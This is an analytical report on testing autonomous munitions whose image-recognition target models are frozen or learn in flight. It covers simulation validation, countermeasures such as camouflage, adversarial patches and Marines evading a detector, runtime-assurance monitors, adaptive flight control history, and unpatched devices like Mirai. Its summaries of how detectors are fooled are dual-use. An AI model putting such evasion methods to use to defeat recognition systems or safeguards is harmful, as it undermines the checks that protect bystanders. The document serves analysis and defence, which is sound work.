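A computer can run 100,000 simulated approaches overnight, and simulation is the only affordable way to cover a grid of 720 combinations. It is also very good at finding faults, and each failure gives engineers something to check on the range. Even a long run of simulated successes is less useful, because its value as evidence depends on how closely the simulator matches the real world.

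Testers can measure the match by flying some of the same approaches for real. They then correct the simulated rate by the average difference:

live error ≈ simulated error + (live failures − simulated failures) / paired flights

Suppose the munition fails in 1 percent of 100,000 simulated approaches. Testers repeat 400 of these approaches live, and the munition fails in 10. The simulator predicted 4 of those failures and no others. The 6 it missed are 1.5 percent of the live flights, so the corrected failure rate is 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 percent, the same as the estimate from the live flights alone. Adding the simulated runs reduces the standard error from 0.78 to 0.61 percentage points, about as much as another 260 live flights would. A simulator that predicted all ten failures would reduce it much further, but one that predicted the right number of failures on the wrong approaches would make the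 estimate less precise than using the live flights alone.

Rare failures are the hardest to check. If a simulator puts the failure rate at 1 in 1,000 and 299 live flights all succeed, the flights are consistent with the simulator but also with a true rate nine times higher. Butler and Finelli similarly warned that a statistical model of software may be accurate for common failures but wrong about rare ones. If developers train an image model on synthetic smoke and testers use the same software to draw the test smoke, the munition may also score well by recognising that software's smoke.

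There is little public evidence from 2025 and 2026 on how well simulation predicts the live behaviour of weapons. The X-62A research jet is probably the best case, but the public accounts of its flights do not appear to compare a predicted failure rate with a measured one. Even if all 27 of its live intercepts in April 2026 went perfectly, those results would rule out only failure rates above 10.5 percent.

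## How quickly do countermeasures defeat a frozen targeting model?

A test result holds only while the vehicles in the field look like the vehicles on the range. An enemy who has studied the munition will try to change how his vehicles look, and how quickly he can do so determines how often an army has to replace a frozen model.

### Torpedoes and heat-seeking missiles

Weapons with fixed targeting methods are much older than machine learning. In 1943 Germany introduced torpedoes that steered towards the noise of a ship's propellers. U-boats carried the first type, the Falke, from March but fired few. Its successor, the Zaunkönig, entered service in August and was first used widely in September against merchant ships and their escorts in the North Atlantic. By the end of that month, transatlantic escorts were towing an American version of Foxer, a British decoy that made far more noise than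 the propellers. A torpedo that chased the decoy circled it until its power ran out.

The Allied decoy, Foxer, therefore appeared about a month after the torpedo's first heavy use, or six months after the Falke. The Allies probably moved that fast because the US Navy had been developing its own acoustic torpedo and understood the principle. Foxer's noise also drowned out the escort's own sonar. German engineers designed a torpedo to counter Foxer, but they had not finished testing it when Germany surrendered in May 1945, more than a year and a half after the decoy appeared.

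Heat-seeking missiles lasted longer. The Soviet Strela-2, a shoulder-fired missile, was in service by 1970. Aircraft crews could distract it with flares, but each flare works only briefly, so a helicopter hovering near the front needs many. In 1981, US forces received an American infrared jammer that protects helicopters continuously. The Soviet Union had already fielded an improved missile, the Strela-3, in 1974. The Strela-2 never became entirely useless, and fighters were still using it in the Gaza war half a century after it entered service.

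Both weapons homed on a single feature that engineers on each side understood. Nobody knows exactly which features a learned model relies on, so an enemy can't design a decoy on paper in the same way, but can still experiment.

### Marines under a cardboard box

Paul Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds* describes the best-known experiment of this kind. A team from DARPA's Squad X programme had built a robot that detected people. Business Insider reports that the team spent six days improving it with a group of Marines, who then devised a game to test it. Eight Marines placed the robot in the middle of a traffic circle and tried to touch it without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and another walked up behind branches from a fir tree. WashU (2023) reports that the Marines got through easily, and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security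 camera by hiding in a cardboard box* reports that they worked out their methods in one day.

This is an anecdote about an old detector, and developers could have added pictures of moving boxes to the training data the next morning. The Marines also had advantages that an enemy in the field usually lacks. They had spent most of a week with the robot, and they found out at once whether a trick had worked. Soldiers under attack by the example munition can see that it hit one vehicle and passed over another, but not why. But if they capture an unexploded munition, they can experiment much as the Marines did.

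Countermeasures also have to be practical in combat. Soldiers can't somersault across a battlefield for long, and a tank hidden under a box can't fight. An enemy is likely to use nets, branches and other things that hide a vehicle without getting in its crew's way.

### What camouflage and printed patterns do to detectors

Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, measured how ordinary camouflage affects an object detector. They trained the detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle, none of them camouflaged, then tested it on 303 photographs of seven of those types under foliage, netting or multi-spectral covers, which also hide a vehicle from sensors other than ordinary cameras. The detector's mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for how accurately it identifies and locates objects, fell from 86.6 on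 uncamouflaged vehicles to 56.8 on camouflaged ones.

The photographs were mostly ground-level close-ups, in which the vehicles remained clearly visible. The detector's main difficulty was telling similar vehicles apart, so the loss may matter less to a munition that only has to identify something as an armoured vehicle. The loss could be larger from the air, where a net can hide a vehicle's whole outline.

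Stein and colleagues also tested a remedy that needs no footage from the field. They used an image generator to add camouflage to the original photographs, then trained the detector on a mix of one quarter edited and three quarters real pictures. The score on camouflaged vehicles rose to 69.9, recovering about 44 percent of the loss, and the score on uncamouflaged vehicles hardly changed. Even drawing plain black bars across the training pictures raised the score on camouflaged vehicles to 62.6, presumably because the detector learned to recognize partly hidden vehicles.

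Training on generated images lowered the score for multi-spectral covers from 75.4 to 70.9. General image generators are trained on few images of such covers. After the team adapted the generator using 14 photographs of real covers, the score reached 79.8, though performance on the other kinds of camouflage fell somewhat. An army can therefore prepare a model for familiar countermeasures in advance, but it needs at least a few pictures of any new countermeasure.

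Printed patterns designed to confuse a detector get more attention than nets, but the evidence for them is weaker. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested some against an older detector that finds cars from above. Pasting the patterns into images digitally lowered the detector's score from 56 to between 6 and 11. They attribute this drop mainly to the design of the patterns, but random patterns in the same places produced 37 to 72 percent of it, lowering the score to between 20 and 40. In real footage from heights of about 40 and 60 metres, printed patterns cut the detector's confidence to between 20 and 75 percent of normal. The placement that worked best in digital images was one of the weaker ones in the real footage.

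Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, found an even smaller effect. In their simulations, the patterns made detectors miss only 3 to 7 percent of the vehicles they would otherwise have found, and any object of the same size produced between half and nine tenths of that effect. They then printed a pattern, put it on die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances that corresponded to the simulated heights. The pattern failed in all 21 trials. By the arithmetic used for failure-free munition trials, this rules out only success rates above 13.3 percent.

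One reason the patterns do poorly is that a single design has to work on every vehicle, from every height and angle. When Shrestha and colleagues fitted a pattern to one image at a time, it always fooled the model they were attacking. An enemy couldn't use this method because it can't know in advance which image a munition will record. Both studies also gave the attacker full access to at least one model, which an enemy would have only after capturing a munition or stealing its software.

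On this evidence, traditional concealment is the bigger problem for a frozen model. But public studies leave out much of what armies do. There appears to be no published measurement of how welded cages affect a detector, or of how often a detector misclassifies an inflatable decoy as a tank.

### Drones in Ukraine

In Ukraine, image models are used against an enemy who adapts to them every day. Most help with the last part of a drone's flight, after a person has chosen the target. Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* describes drones that fly the final 100 to 1,000 metres by themselves. According to CSIS, the range at which drones can recognise targets has grown from 300 metres to up to 2 kilometres in ideal conditions. *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) discusses the V2U and the Shahed, the Russian drones most often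 mentioned in connection with these models.

The makers' claims are mostly about price and supply. The Decoder reports that The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, already mass-produces a navigation module and sells it for $50 to $100. That price is low enough for a drone that flies only once.

CSIS put drone hit rates at 10 to 20 percent without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80 percent with it. These are informed estimates from dozens of interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers, not results of counted trials. Breaking Defense (2025) noted that the report's author, Kateryna Bondar, once advised the Ukrainian government. Crews who used to need eight or nine drones for a target now often need one or two. That figure fits the hit rates, but probably because it comes from the same interviews.

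These figures also provide little evidence of how fast a recognition model goes out of date, because they compare drones that lose their pilot's signal with drones that can finish the flight alone. Most of the gain therefore comes from beating jammers and making up for unskilled pilots. A drone can keep following a vehicle that a pilot has marked even if its model would label the vehicle wrongly. CSIS adds that precision is not very high and that Ukrainian forces often expect a hit within a reasonable radius of the target.

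Independent researchers are more cautious about what the drones can do. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, found that both sides made limited use of AI, for tasks such as homing, locking on to a target and recognising images. More than a year later, УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), a report by a Ukrainian news agency, still concluded that AI could not fully replace the operator. Some individual drones may be more autonomous than this, as the Red Cross official who spoke of autonomous weapons on the battlefield believed.

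Each side's moves are easier to describe than the time they take. Russian jamming cut the link between pilots and drones, so Ukrainian engineers retrained publicly available AI models on footage from the front. Russian crews hide their vehicles, and drivers swerve when they see a drone coming. CSIS reports that recognition software can detect decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, but that it needs a constant supply of new data to stay accurate. Both can be true if a new decoy works until engineers have labelled enough pictures of it.

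Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how quickly countermeasures defeat a frozen targeting model. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said in March 2026 that the country had to beat Russia "in every technological cycle" (quoted in Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026, *Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*), but he did not say how long a cycle lasts.

### Footage for retraining

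Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) reports Fedorov's announcement that allies could now use Ukraine's battlefield data to train AI for drones. The ministry says the collection holds millions of labelled frames from tens of thousands of combat flights. The title of Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* gives an idea of the daily volume. The footage includes attacks on vehicles and soldiers, and their attempts to escape, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government-backed outlet. OECD's *Ukraine Grants Defense Firms Access to AI Platform for Autonomous Military Drones* (2026) records that in August the ministry gave Ukrainian arms makers access to its training platform, Avengers Labs.

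Private contractors have large collections too. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reported that a company called Enabled Intelligence planned to train models on 500,000 hours of video. Labelling one frame from each minute would mean labelling 30 million frames. At 10 seconds a frame, that would take about 83,000 hours, or roughly 40 people working for a year. Armies with this much footage are more likely to run short of people who can identify what it shows.

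RBC-Ukraine reports that Ukraine's platform lets partners train on data that the ministry keeps updating, without giving them direct access to sensitive databases. This protects secrets but presumably makes it harder for partners to look for mislabelled trucks or scenes that the enemy staged. If many companies train on the same frames, their models may also have the same gaps, and a disguise that defeats one company's munition could defeat the others' too. The data is also less suitable for a partner that expects to fight elsewhere, because most of the vehicles in it are Russian ones in Ukrainian fields.

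### How air forces refresh threat data

Air forces already update their aircraft's threat data regularly. A combat aircraft's radar-warning system compares each signal it receives with the known emitters in its mission data file. On the F-35, the file also helps the aircraft tell friend from foe, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35*. The 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing and the US Reprogramming Laboratory keep the F-35's files up to date (Defense Daily, 2022).

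Published times for an update run from minutes to months, mainly because they measure different parts of the process. The quarterly schedule for F-15s and B-52s covered the whole cycle, as does the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing's three-hour goal. Under a U.S. Air Force instruction for one base, urgent changes should reach the field within 72 hours, but that period begins only after someone has validated the change, and commanders can negotiate a longer one. For Ukraine's F-16s, a squadron in the wing spent two weeks figuring out an unfamiliar electronic-warfare system before it went abroad to develop a file with a partner. The squadron's director called this "unheard of", according to the wing's *Dominate the spectrum*.

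Sending the finished file is quick compared with the rest of the process. Air Force Reserve Command reported that the Air Force has sent one by satellite to an F-16 in flight, and Tinker Air Force Base's *AWACS demonstrates historic firsts, receives and processes in-air EW updates in minutes* describes a similar trial with a radar aircraft.

Analysis and testing are the slow steps. As of 2022 the wing handled more than 70 systems for more than 40 countries, its commander told The War Zone. He expected only updates for the most dangerous threats to meet the three-hour goal, Breaking Defense reported. His successor went to a trade show in December 2024 looking for software to speed up the work and was "not sold yet" on what he found. The operational test office, DOT&E, found in its fiscal 2020 report that the F-35 laboratory still lacked the equipment to test mission data fully under realistic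 stress. That finding is old, but the F-35 is one of the Pentagon's most expensive weapons, and a cheap munition is unlikely to get a better laboratory.

An image model is also harder to update than a mission data file. Engineers can add a radar to the file as a separate entry without changing the others. Retraining a model on a new kind of net can change how it labels other objects, so engineers have to repeat the old tests. The wing's times are probably close to the best an army could achieve with munitions.

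### What faster updates are worth

A simple calculation shows how much an army gains from replacing a model more often. Suppose countermeasures arrive at random at an average rate λ, and the first one to arrive makes the model useless until the next update. The chance that the model is still useful t weeks after release is e^(−λt). Averaged over an update interval of T weeks, its effectiveness is

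(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ e^(−λt) dt = (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

If a model lasts 8 weeks on average, λ is 1/8 per week. With updates every 2 weeks, λT is 0.25 and the average effectiveness is about 88 percent. With updates every 26 weeks, it is about 30 percent.

| Update interval | Mean life of 4 weeks | Mean life of 8 weeks | Mean life of 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 79% | 88% | 96% |
| 4 weeks | 63% | 79% | 93% |
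| 13 weeks | 30% | 49% | 79% |
| 26 weeks | 15% | 30% | 63% |

The 8-week figure is only an illustration. A decoy for the acoustic torpedo appeared after about a month, and the Marines needed a day to find a countermeasure, while the Strela-2 remained a threat for decades. An army that doesn't know which of these cases its model resembles can't choose a sensible interval from the table. It could find out by running each old version on new footage every week and recording when the scores drop.

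A model starts to age when engineers stop collecting images, but the formula counts only from when crews load it, so it overstates the average. In the earlier example of a retraining cycle, engineers needed 2 days after collection to retrain the model and 10 to test it. The chance that no new countermeasure appears in those 12 days is e^(−12/56), or about 81 percent, which lowers the average for two-weekly updates from 88 to 71 percent. Halving the tests to 5 days would raise the average to 78 percent. Commanders will be tempted by the seven-point gain, but the calculation measures only how well the munition finds its targets. It omits any mistaken strikes on buses that the other 5 days of testing would have prevented.

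In another respect the formula is too harsh, because few countermeasures make a weapon useless. If a countermeasure leaves a share r of the model's effectiveness, and later ones do no further damage, the average becomes

r + (1 − r) × (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

In tests by Stein and colleagues, camouflage reduced a detector's score to about 66 percent of its original value. Using that figure for r, although it is not a hit rate, gives 96 percent with updates every 2 weeks and 76 percent with updates every 26 weeks. The advantage of the faster schedule shrinks from 58 percentage points to 20, so an army might reasonably prefer fewer versions with longer tests. But the formula assumes that each update restores the model completely, whereas retraining on artificial camouflage recovered less than half of the loss.

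Countermeasures don't arrive at a steady rate either. An enemy can hardly study a munition that is still in its depot, so a model may stay effective for years in peacetime but only a few weeks once war begins. Col. Joshua Koslov, the wing's former commander, expected adversaries to save some radar modes for wartime for this reason. An army could likewise hold back a version of its image model that the enemy has never faced, but it would then have to use that version in war without any evidence from the field.

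Finally, the formula treats a countermeasure as if it reached every vehicle at once. A radar can change its signal through software within seconds, so the case for jammers that learn in flight is fairly strong. Nets and cages have to be made, delivered and fitted, which can take weeks, so engineers may photograph the first examples before most vehicles have them. A munition that flies for 14 hours is unlikely to encounter a disguise invented after its launch.

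The exception is an enemy who prepares a disguise in secret and puts it on hundreds of vehicles the night before an offensive. No replacement model would be ready by morning. Learning in flight would probably not help much either, since the munitions would have no correct labels for the new disguise. The army's best response would be to hold back its remaining munitions and use other weapons until engineers had pictures of the disguise to work with.

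## Can adaptation be kept within tested limits?

Testers can't try every model that a munition might learn in the field. Advocates of adaptation say testers don't have to, as long as a simple, well-tested safeguard prevents unintended harm whatever the munition has learned. Aircraft engineers have worked on this idea for decades and have flown learning control systems both with and without such a safeguard.

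### A backup that takes over in time

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The jet dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic collision-avoidance system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this case to explain runtime assurance. The unreliable component here was the unconscious pilot, but it could equally be a neural network.

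The best-known design is the Simplex architecture. It works in four steps, many times a second:

1. A complex controller, which may be learning, proposes a command.
2. A monitor reads the aircraft's position, speed and attitude.
3. The monitor works out whether a simple backup controller could still keep the aircraft within its limits if the command went ahead.
4. If it could, the command goes through. If not, the backup takes over.

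The third step matters most, because switching to the backup at the limit itself is too late. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything yet, but it cannot brake in time. *Certified Control* (2021) describes a "recovery region", the set of states from which the backup can always regain control. The system switches to the backup at the edge of that region.

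Suppose the example munition must stay inside an assigned area, and its backup is a hard turn away from the boundary. In still air the radius of the turn is

r = v² / (g · tan φ)

where v is the speed, g is gravity and φ is the bank angle. At 30 metres a second and 45 degrees of bank, r is about 92 metres. If the munition needs half a second to react and bank, it covers another 15 metres, and its position estimate may be off by 50. The monitor therefore has to order the turn at least 157 metres before the boundary, and earlier with a tailwind.

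None of this depends on how the complex controller works. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers need not repeat the safety verification when that controller changes, which supports the case for learning in flight. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed Simplex to try out new controllers and to update control systems while they run.

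The guarantee fails if the real aircraft behaves very differently from the engineers' model of it. The monitor and backup can also break, and they give an attacker more to attack. Engineers normally also have to prove in advance that the backup is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation. In one case study, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

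### The X-15 that shook itself apart

The X-15 was an American rocket plane that flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968. One of the three aircraft had the MH-96, a control system that adjusted its own gains. A gain sets how far the control surfaces move for a given error in the aircraft's motion, and an aircraft needs higher gains in thin air than in dense air.

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reconstructed the rule. The MH-96 kept each gain as high as it could without making the aircraft unstable. To do so it computed

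y = |filtered command| − k

where the filter passed only the frequencies at which instability would show up, and k was the largest oscillation that the designers would accept. The system lowered the gain when it saw too much oscillation and otherwise raised it. Pilots generally rated this aircraft as highly as the two with conventional controls, or higher.

On November 15, 1967, Major Michael Adams flew the X-15 above 260,000 feet. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, describes what happened. A minute after launch, the motor of a wingtip experiment began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Malfunction lights came on. Adams carried out a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre, and the nose began to drift to the right. He switched to a second control stick but apparently forgot the required step of disengaging the MH-96,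 the adaptive control system. Ground controllers kept telling him that he looked good. Just under four minutes after launch, he reported a spin.

The aircraft came out of the spin about half a minute later, upside down in a 45-degree dive. Seven seconds after that, the MH-96 began driving the control surfaces back and forth to their limits at full speed. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds later, and Adams died. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only aerospace accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

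Barshi and colleagues blame the arcing for starting the accident, but they conclude that oscillations of the MH-96, the adaptive system, produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft. The system's tendency to oscillate near maximum gain was already known. They also think the flight could very likely have been saved if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of trouble.

The MH-96 case suggests that tightly limiting how much a system can learn may not make it safe. The MH-96 adjusted only one gain for each axis of motion, far less than any target model would need to change. Its protection against instability was part of the adaptive system, so the two failed together. The remaining safeguard was a pilot with a switch, who was overloaded at the time, and a munition out of contact has no one who can intervene.

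Dydek and colleagues also designed a modern adaptive controller and simulated how it would respond if one control surface suddenly lost 80 percent of its effectiveness, which they used to represent the electrical fault. The simulated MH-96 lost the aircraft, while the new controller completed the flight. Their conclusion that modern controllers would have made every X-15 flight safe is too strong, because they tested only one assumed failure and already knew it was coming. According to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*, the adaptive control system planned for the agency's Space Launch System rocket borrows from the X-15's.

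### NASA's adaptive F-15

In the 2000s NASA tried again with a heavily modified F-15. A conventional controller calculated how the aircraft should respond to the pilot's stick, and small neural networks added corrections when the real response differed. Burken, Hanson and colleagues, in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, give the learning rule as

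dW/dt = −G · (Z·B + L·|Z|·W)

Here W stands for the network's weights, B for its inputs and Z for a signal based on the tracking error. G sets how fast the network learns, and L pulls the weights back towards zero so they can't grow without limit. The network for pitch had only seven weights. Engineers capped the size of these weights and set the system to ignore errors not much larger than those of a healthy aircraft.

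Engineers simulated the damage. In one set of flights, they changed how the canards (small wings near the nose) responded, which made the aircraft less stable. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports the phase margin, roughly how much extra lag a control loop can take before it becomes unstable. At the worst setting flown both with and without adaptation, the margin was 46.3 degrees with it and 17.4 without. But the weights never clearly settled. They kept changing when the pilot repeated a test manoeuvre, and one reached its cap.

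In the other set, the flight computers froze the left stabilator, one of the two tail surfaces that control pitch and roll. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes report in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* that adaptation generally improved pitch but tended to make the aircraft rock from side to side as the pilot tried to correct it. Changing one weight in the roll network would have fixed this. The network never made the change because a rule for ignoring small errors, meant to stop it from learning too much, filtered out the errors it needed to learn from.

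NASA then changed the networks' inputs, slowed learning during abrupt manoeuvres and made old weights decay. Pilots rated precise formation flying with the stabilator frozen, on a scale where lower is better. Their ratings averaged 4 without adaptation, 5 with the first version and 3 with the improved one. Burken and colleagues caution that they would need more data to rate the first version definitively. One pilot's rating without adaptation also improved from 5 to 3 between two attempts, presumably because the pilot had learned to fly the damaged aircraft.

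To keep these flights safe, engineers examined what would happen if a network suddenly commanded a control surface to its limit and held it there, which they called a "hardover", rather than predicting what the networks would learn. In *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, Larson, Burken and colleagues describe a simulated hardover in which a monitor cut the network off at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a similar test of the roll controls, the monitor never triggered.

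They replaced it with a limiter that monitored the network's commands instead of waiting for the aircraft to respond. It let commands change freely within a window that slowly followed them. If a command kept moving in one direction and reached the edge of the window, the limiter held it there and stopped the network from learning. If the command stayed at the edge for a set time (a tenth of a second in pitch, a quarter of a second in roll and yaw), the conventional controller took over. With this limiter, the same hardover peaked at about 2.3 g. The team inserted hardovers at half-second intervals throughout its simulated manoeuvres, and generally didn't fly conditions in which the loads exceeded 80 percent of the airframe's design limit.

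The conventional controller also had a sound aircraft to take over, because the damage wasn't real.

### What certification has achieved since

Since then, certification work has made more progress on bounding a system's behaviour than on assuring the learning within those bounds. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269-21, sets out an architecture for runtime assurance as an alternative to proving at design time that a complex function is safe. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, whose group included people from the FAA and Boeing, explained the reasoning for the revision. The earlier title, which they give, covered only the flight behaviour of unmanned aircraft, and the 2021 revision broadened it to aircraft systems in general.

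The standard's wording could cover a controller that learns, but setting limits around a controller does not amount to approving the controller itself. No civil aviation authority appears to have certified a neural network that keeps learning in passenger service.

### Fencing in a target model

Designers can put similar limits on the munition's image model. Suppose only its last layer can learn, and the score for "armoured vehicle" is w · z, where z is the list of numbers from the frozen layers and w holds the weights. If an update changes the weights by Δw, the score can change by at most

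|Δw · z| ≤ ‖Δw‖ · ‖z‖

where ‖ ‖ means the length of a list of numbers treated as an arrow. If ‖z‖ is 20 and the munition may never move its weights more than 0.05 from the approved ones, no score can move by more than 1. Testers can then go through their images and find every bus that scores more than 1 below the threshold for attack. No permitted update can turn those into targets. In this narrow sense, they have tested every model the munition could become.

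The limit has to apply to the total distance from the approved weights, since small steps add up. A limit that keeps the munition from learning to attack a bus that scores 2 below the threshold also keeps it from learning to attack a tank under a new cage with the same score. A looser limit lets the munition learn to recognize the tank, but it also means adaptation could push more buses above the threshold.

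The munition could also test each update before using it, and discard any update that makes the model worse at recognizing buses. Because the earlier layers are frozen, the munition can store their 512 output numbers for each test image instead of the image itself. Ten thousand images take about 20 megabytes, and scoring them takes about 5 million multiplications, which a small chip can do in well under a second.

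Such a test is good at catching forgetting but much worse at catching errors the model learns about something new, because the stored images all date from before launch. If an enemy trains the munition to classify a certain trailer as a tank, the update will pass unless the developers happened to include a similar trailer among the stored images.

Finally, the munition can keep the approved model and revert to it. This was a workable fallback on the F-15 because the conventional controller could fly the aircraft. But an approved target model may be useless in the conditions that made the munition start learning, such as the first snow of the year, so the safe fallback for a target model is to attack nothing.

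### The hardover test for a target model

The F-15 engineers could tolerate an unpredictable network because sensors measured the aircraft's motion 80 times a second, and a simple program could compare that motion with what the pilot had asked for.

A weapon's monitor can check many things in the same way. It can read the munition's position from the navigation system and its flight time from a clock. On a drone carrying several bombs, it can count the releases. These readings can be wrong, as the X-15's were after the electrical fault, and jamming can corrupt the position. But they don't come from the target model, so nothing the model learns can change them.

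No such reading exists for "tank". The army put a learned model on the munition because nobody could write a simple, verifiable program that recognises tanks. If such a program existed, the army would use it to choose the targets.

Engineers can still ask, as the F-15 team did, what happens if the model goes as wrong as it can, which here means labeling every vehicle as a tank. The monitor keeps the munition inside its area and ends the flight on time, and a one-way munition can make only one strike. Within those limits, the munition attacks the first vehicle it sees. That is acceptable over a stretch of front where only soldiers drive, but not on a road that buses use.

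So limits of this kind suit control much better than recognition. An army could reasonably let a munition's autopilot adapt to wind or a damaged fin while keeping its target-recognition model frozen. Burken and colleagues cite a 2006 paper on flight tests of an adaptive autopilot for precision-guided munitions.

### Second sensors, vetoes and short target lists

The best reply is that the monitor only has to rule out enough things that aren't tanks, rather than recognise a tank. A second sensor can help rule them out.

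Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, build on such a check for self-driving cars. A lidar, which measures distance with laser light, feeds a conventional program that is certain to detect any obstacle whose height y satisfies

y ≥ k·x + b

where x is the distance and k and b depend on the sensor and the program. If the neural network misses such an obstacle, the car stops. The check covers whether an obstacle exists, not what it is. That is enough for a car, which should avoid hitting anything solid. For a munition, the existence of an object is no reason to attack it.

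But lidar can also measure size. Suppose there are 100 civilian vehicles in the munition's area: 60 cars, 5 buses, 15 tractors with trailers and 20 lorries. A fixed rule that rejects anything much shorter or longer than a tank would exclude the cars and buses, so the number of vehicles at risk in the hardover test would fall from 100 to 35, whatever the model has learned. The remaining tractors with trailers and lorries are the vehicles a model is most likely to confuse with a tank. The rule will also reject some tanks when nets change their outline, and a lidar adds cost and emits light that an enemy can detect.

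A second learned model that uses thermal images instead of visible light could separate tanks from lorries better. But engineers can't verify it either, and both models may fail on the same hard cases. The check must also be independent of the model it checks. Bansal and colleagues note that certification standards bar the safety layer from using unverifiable outputs of a neural network. They work out when an exception is safe, and their main example is a lane detector that doesn't depend on the obstacle detector being supervised. A check that started from the target model's own label would not be independent in this way.

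Designers can also let the munition attack only if both the approved model and the learning one identify a target. The munition then never attacks a vehicle that the approved model would have rejected, so learning can only make it more selective. This is probably the most useful limit for protecting bystanders, and it requires almost no extra resources. It doesn't help when the approved model can't recognize tanks under the enemy's newest disguise. Less obviously, a munition that has learned to reject real tanks flies on and encounters more tractors, any of which it could attack by mistake.

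A short list of permitted targets helps only to the extent that something other than the learning model can check whether a target is on it. If the list contains one type of tank, the model still determines what counts as that tank. But radars transmit, so a fixed program can compare a signal's frequency and pulse pattern with a stored table. A munition that attacks only listed radars would therefore do fairly well in the hardover test. The table has to be narrow, because Patriot's criteria for identifying radar-hunting missiles were so broad that a British Tornado met them. Even with a narrow table, the program can't tell from the signal who is standing next to the antenna. And if the enemy changes the radar's signal through software, the munition won't attack it, even though advocates of adaptation want weapons to learn such new signals.

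## What happened to civilian devices that could not be patched

If a munition's target model can't correct a mistake by adapting within tested limits, the mistake stays in the weapon until someone installs a new version. Makers of cameras, phones, medical pumps and home routers have sold millions of products whose flaws went unfixed for years, so there is a long record of the consequences.

Products go unpatched for several reasons. Some code sits in read-only memory, which nobody can rewrite after the chip leaves the factory. Other products cannot receive updates safely. Makers also go out of business or end their support. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Proxy Services Exploiting End of Life Routers* describes an "end of life" router as one that its maker no longer sells or supports, so it gets no more security patches. Even when a patch exists, the owner may not install it. Many small routers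 need someone to log in to an administration page or load the new software by hand, according to the FBI's *AVrecon Malware-Infected Routers Exploited as Residential Proxies by SocksEscort* (2026). A maker may also have to recertify a product after changing it, and a small fix may not seem worth the cost.

The example munition could run into any of these problems. An army that buys it in 2026 may find in 2036 that the maker has closed, that half the crates are still unopened, or that it has no money for another round of trials.

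### Cameras and routers with factory passwords

Mirai was a program that hijacked internet-connected cameras, video recorders and home routers and combined them into a botnet, a network of devices under one attacker's control. It became active on August 1, 2016. Makers had shipped these products with well-known factory logins, so Mirai could take them over without exploiting a sophisticated flaw.

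*Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, used Mirai's source code to show how it spread. An infected device contacted random internet addresses and, when one answered, tried ten logins drawn at random from a list of 62. If exactly one of the 62 works and the ten are all different, a visit has a 10/62, or about 16 percent, chance of success. The chance that at least one of ten visits succeeds is about 83 percent.

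The Mirai botnet doubled in size every 76 minutes in its first hours, according to *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*, a retrospective by study co-author Bursztein. At that rate, one infected device becomes about 57,000 in 20 hours, close to the nearly 65,000 the researchers counted. Mirai peaked at 600,000 devices in late November 2016 and fell to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017, according to eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet*. Its operators used it to flood websites with traffic. On October 21, 2016, they attacked Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and disrupted access to Amazon, Netflix and Twitter.

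Restarting a device removed the infection but not the weak password, so the device could be infected again at the next scan. Owners had little reason to act, since most of the damage was to other people. Crews with a faulty munition may be in a similar position, because they are more likely to notice a tank it missed than a bus it hit several kilometres away.

Deutsche Telekom's routers show the value of a working update path, although that path also helped the attackers. In late November 2016 a variant of Mirai attacked the routers through the company's remote management system, and 900,000 went offline. The company fixed them fairly quickly through automatic updates, with little effort from customers. Bursztein concluded that automatic patching should be mandatory, because people "set and forget" such devices.

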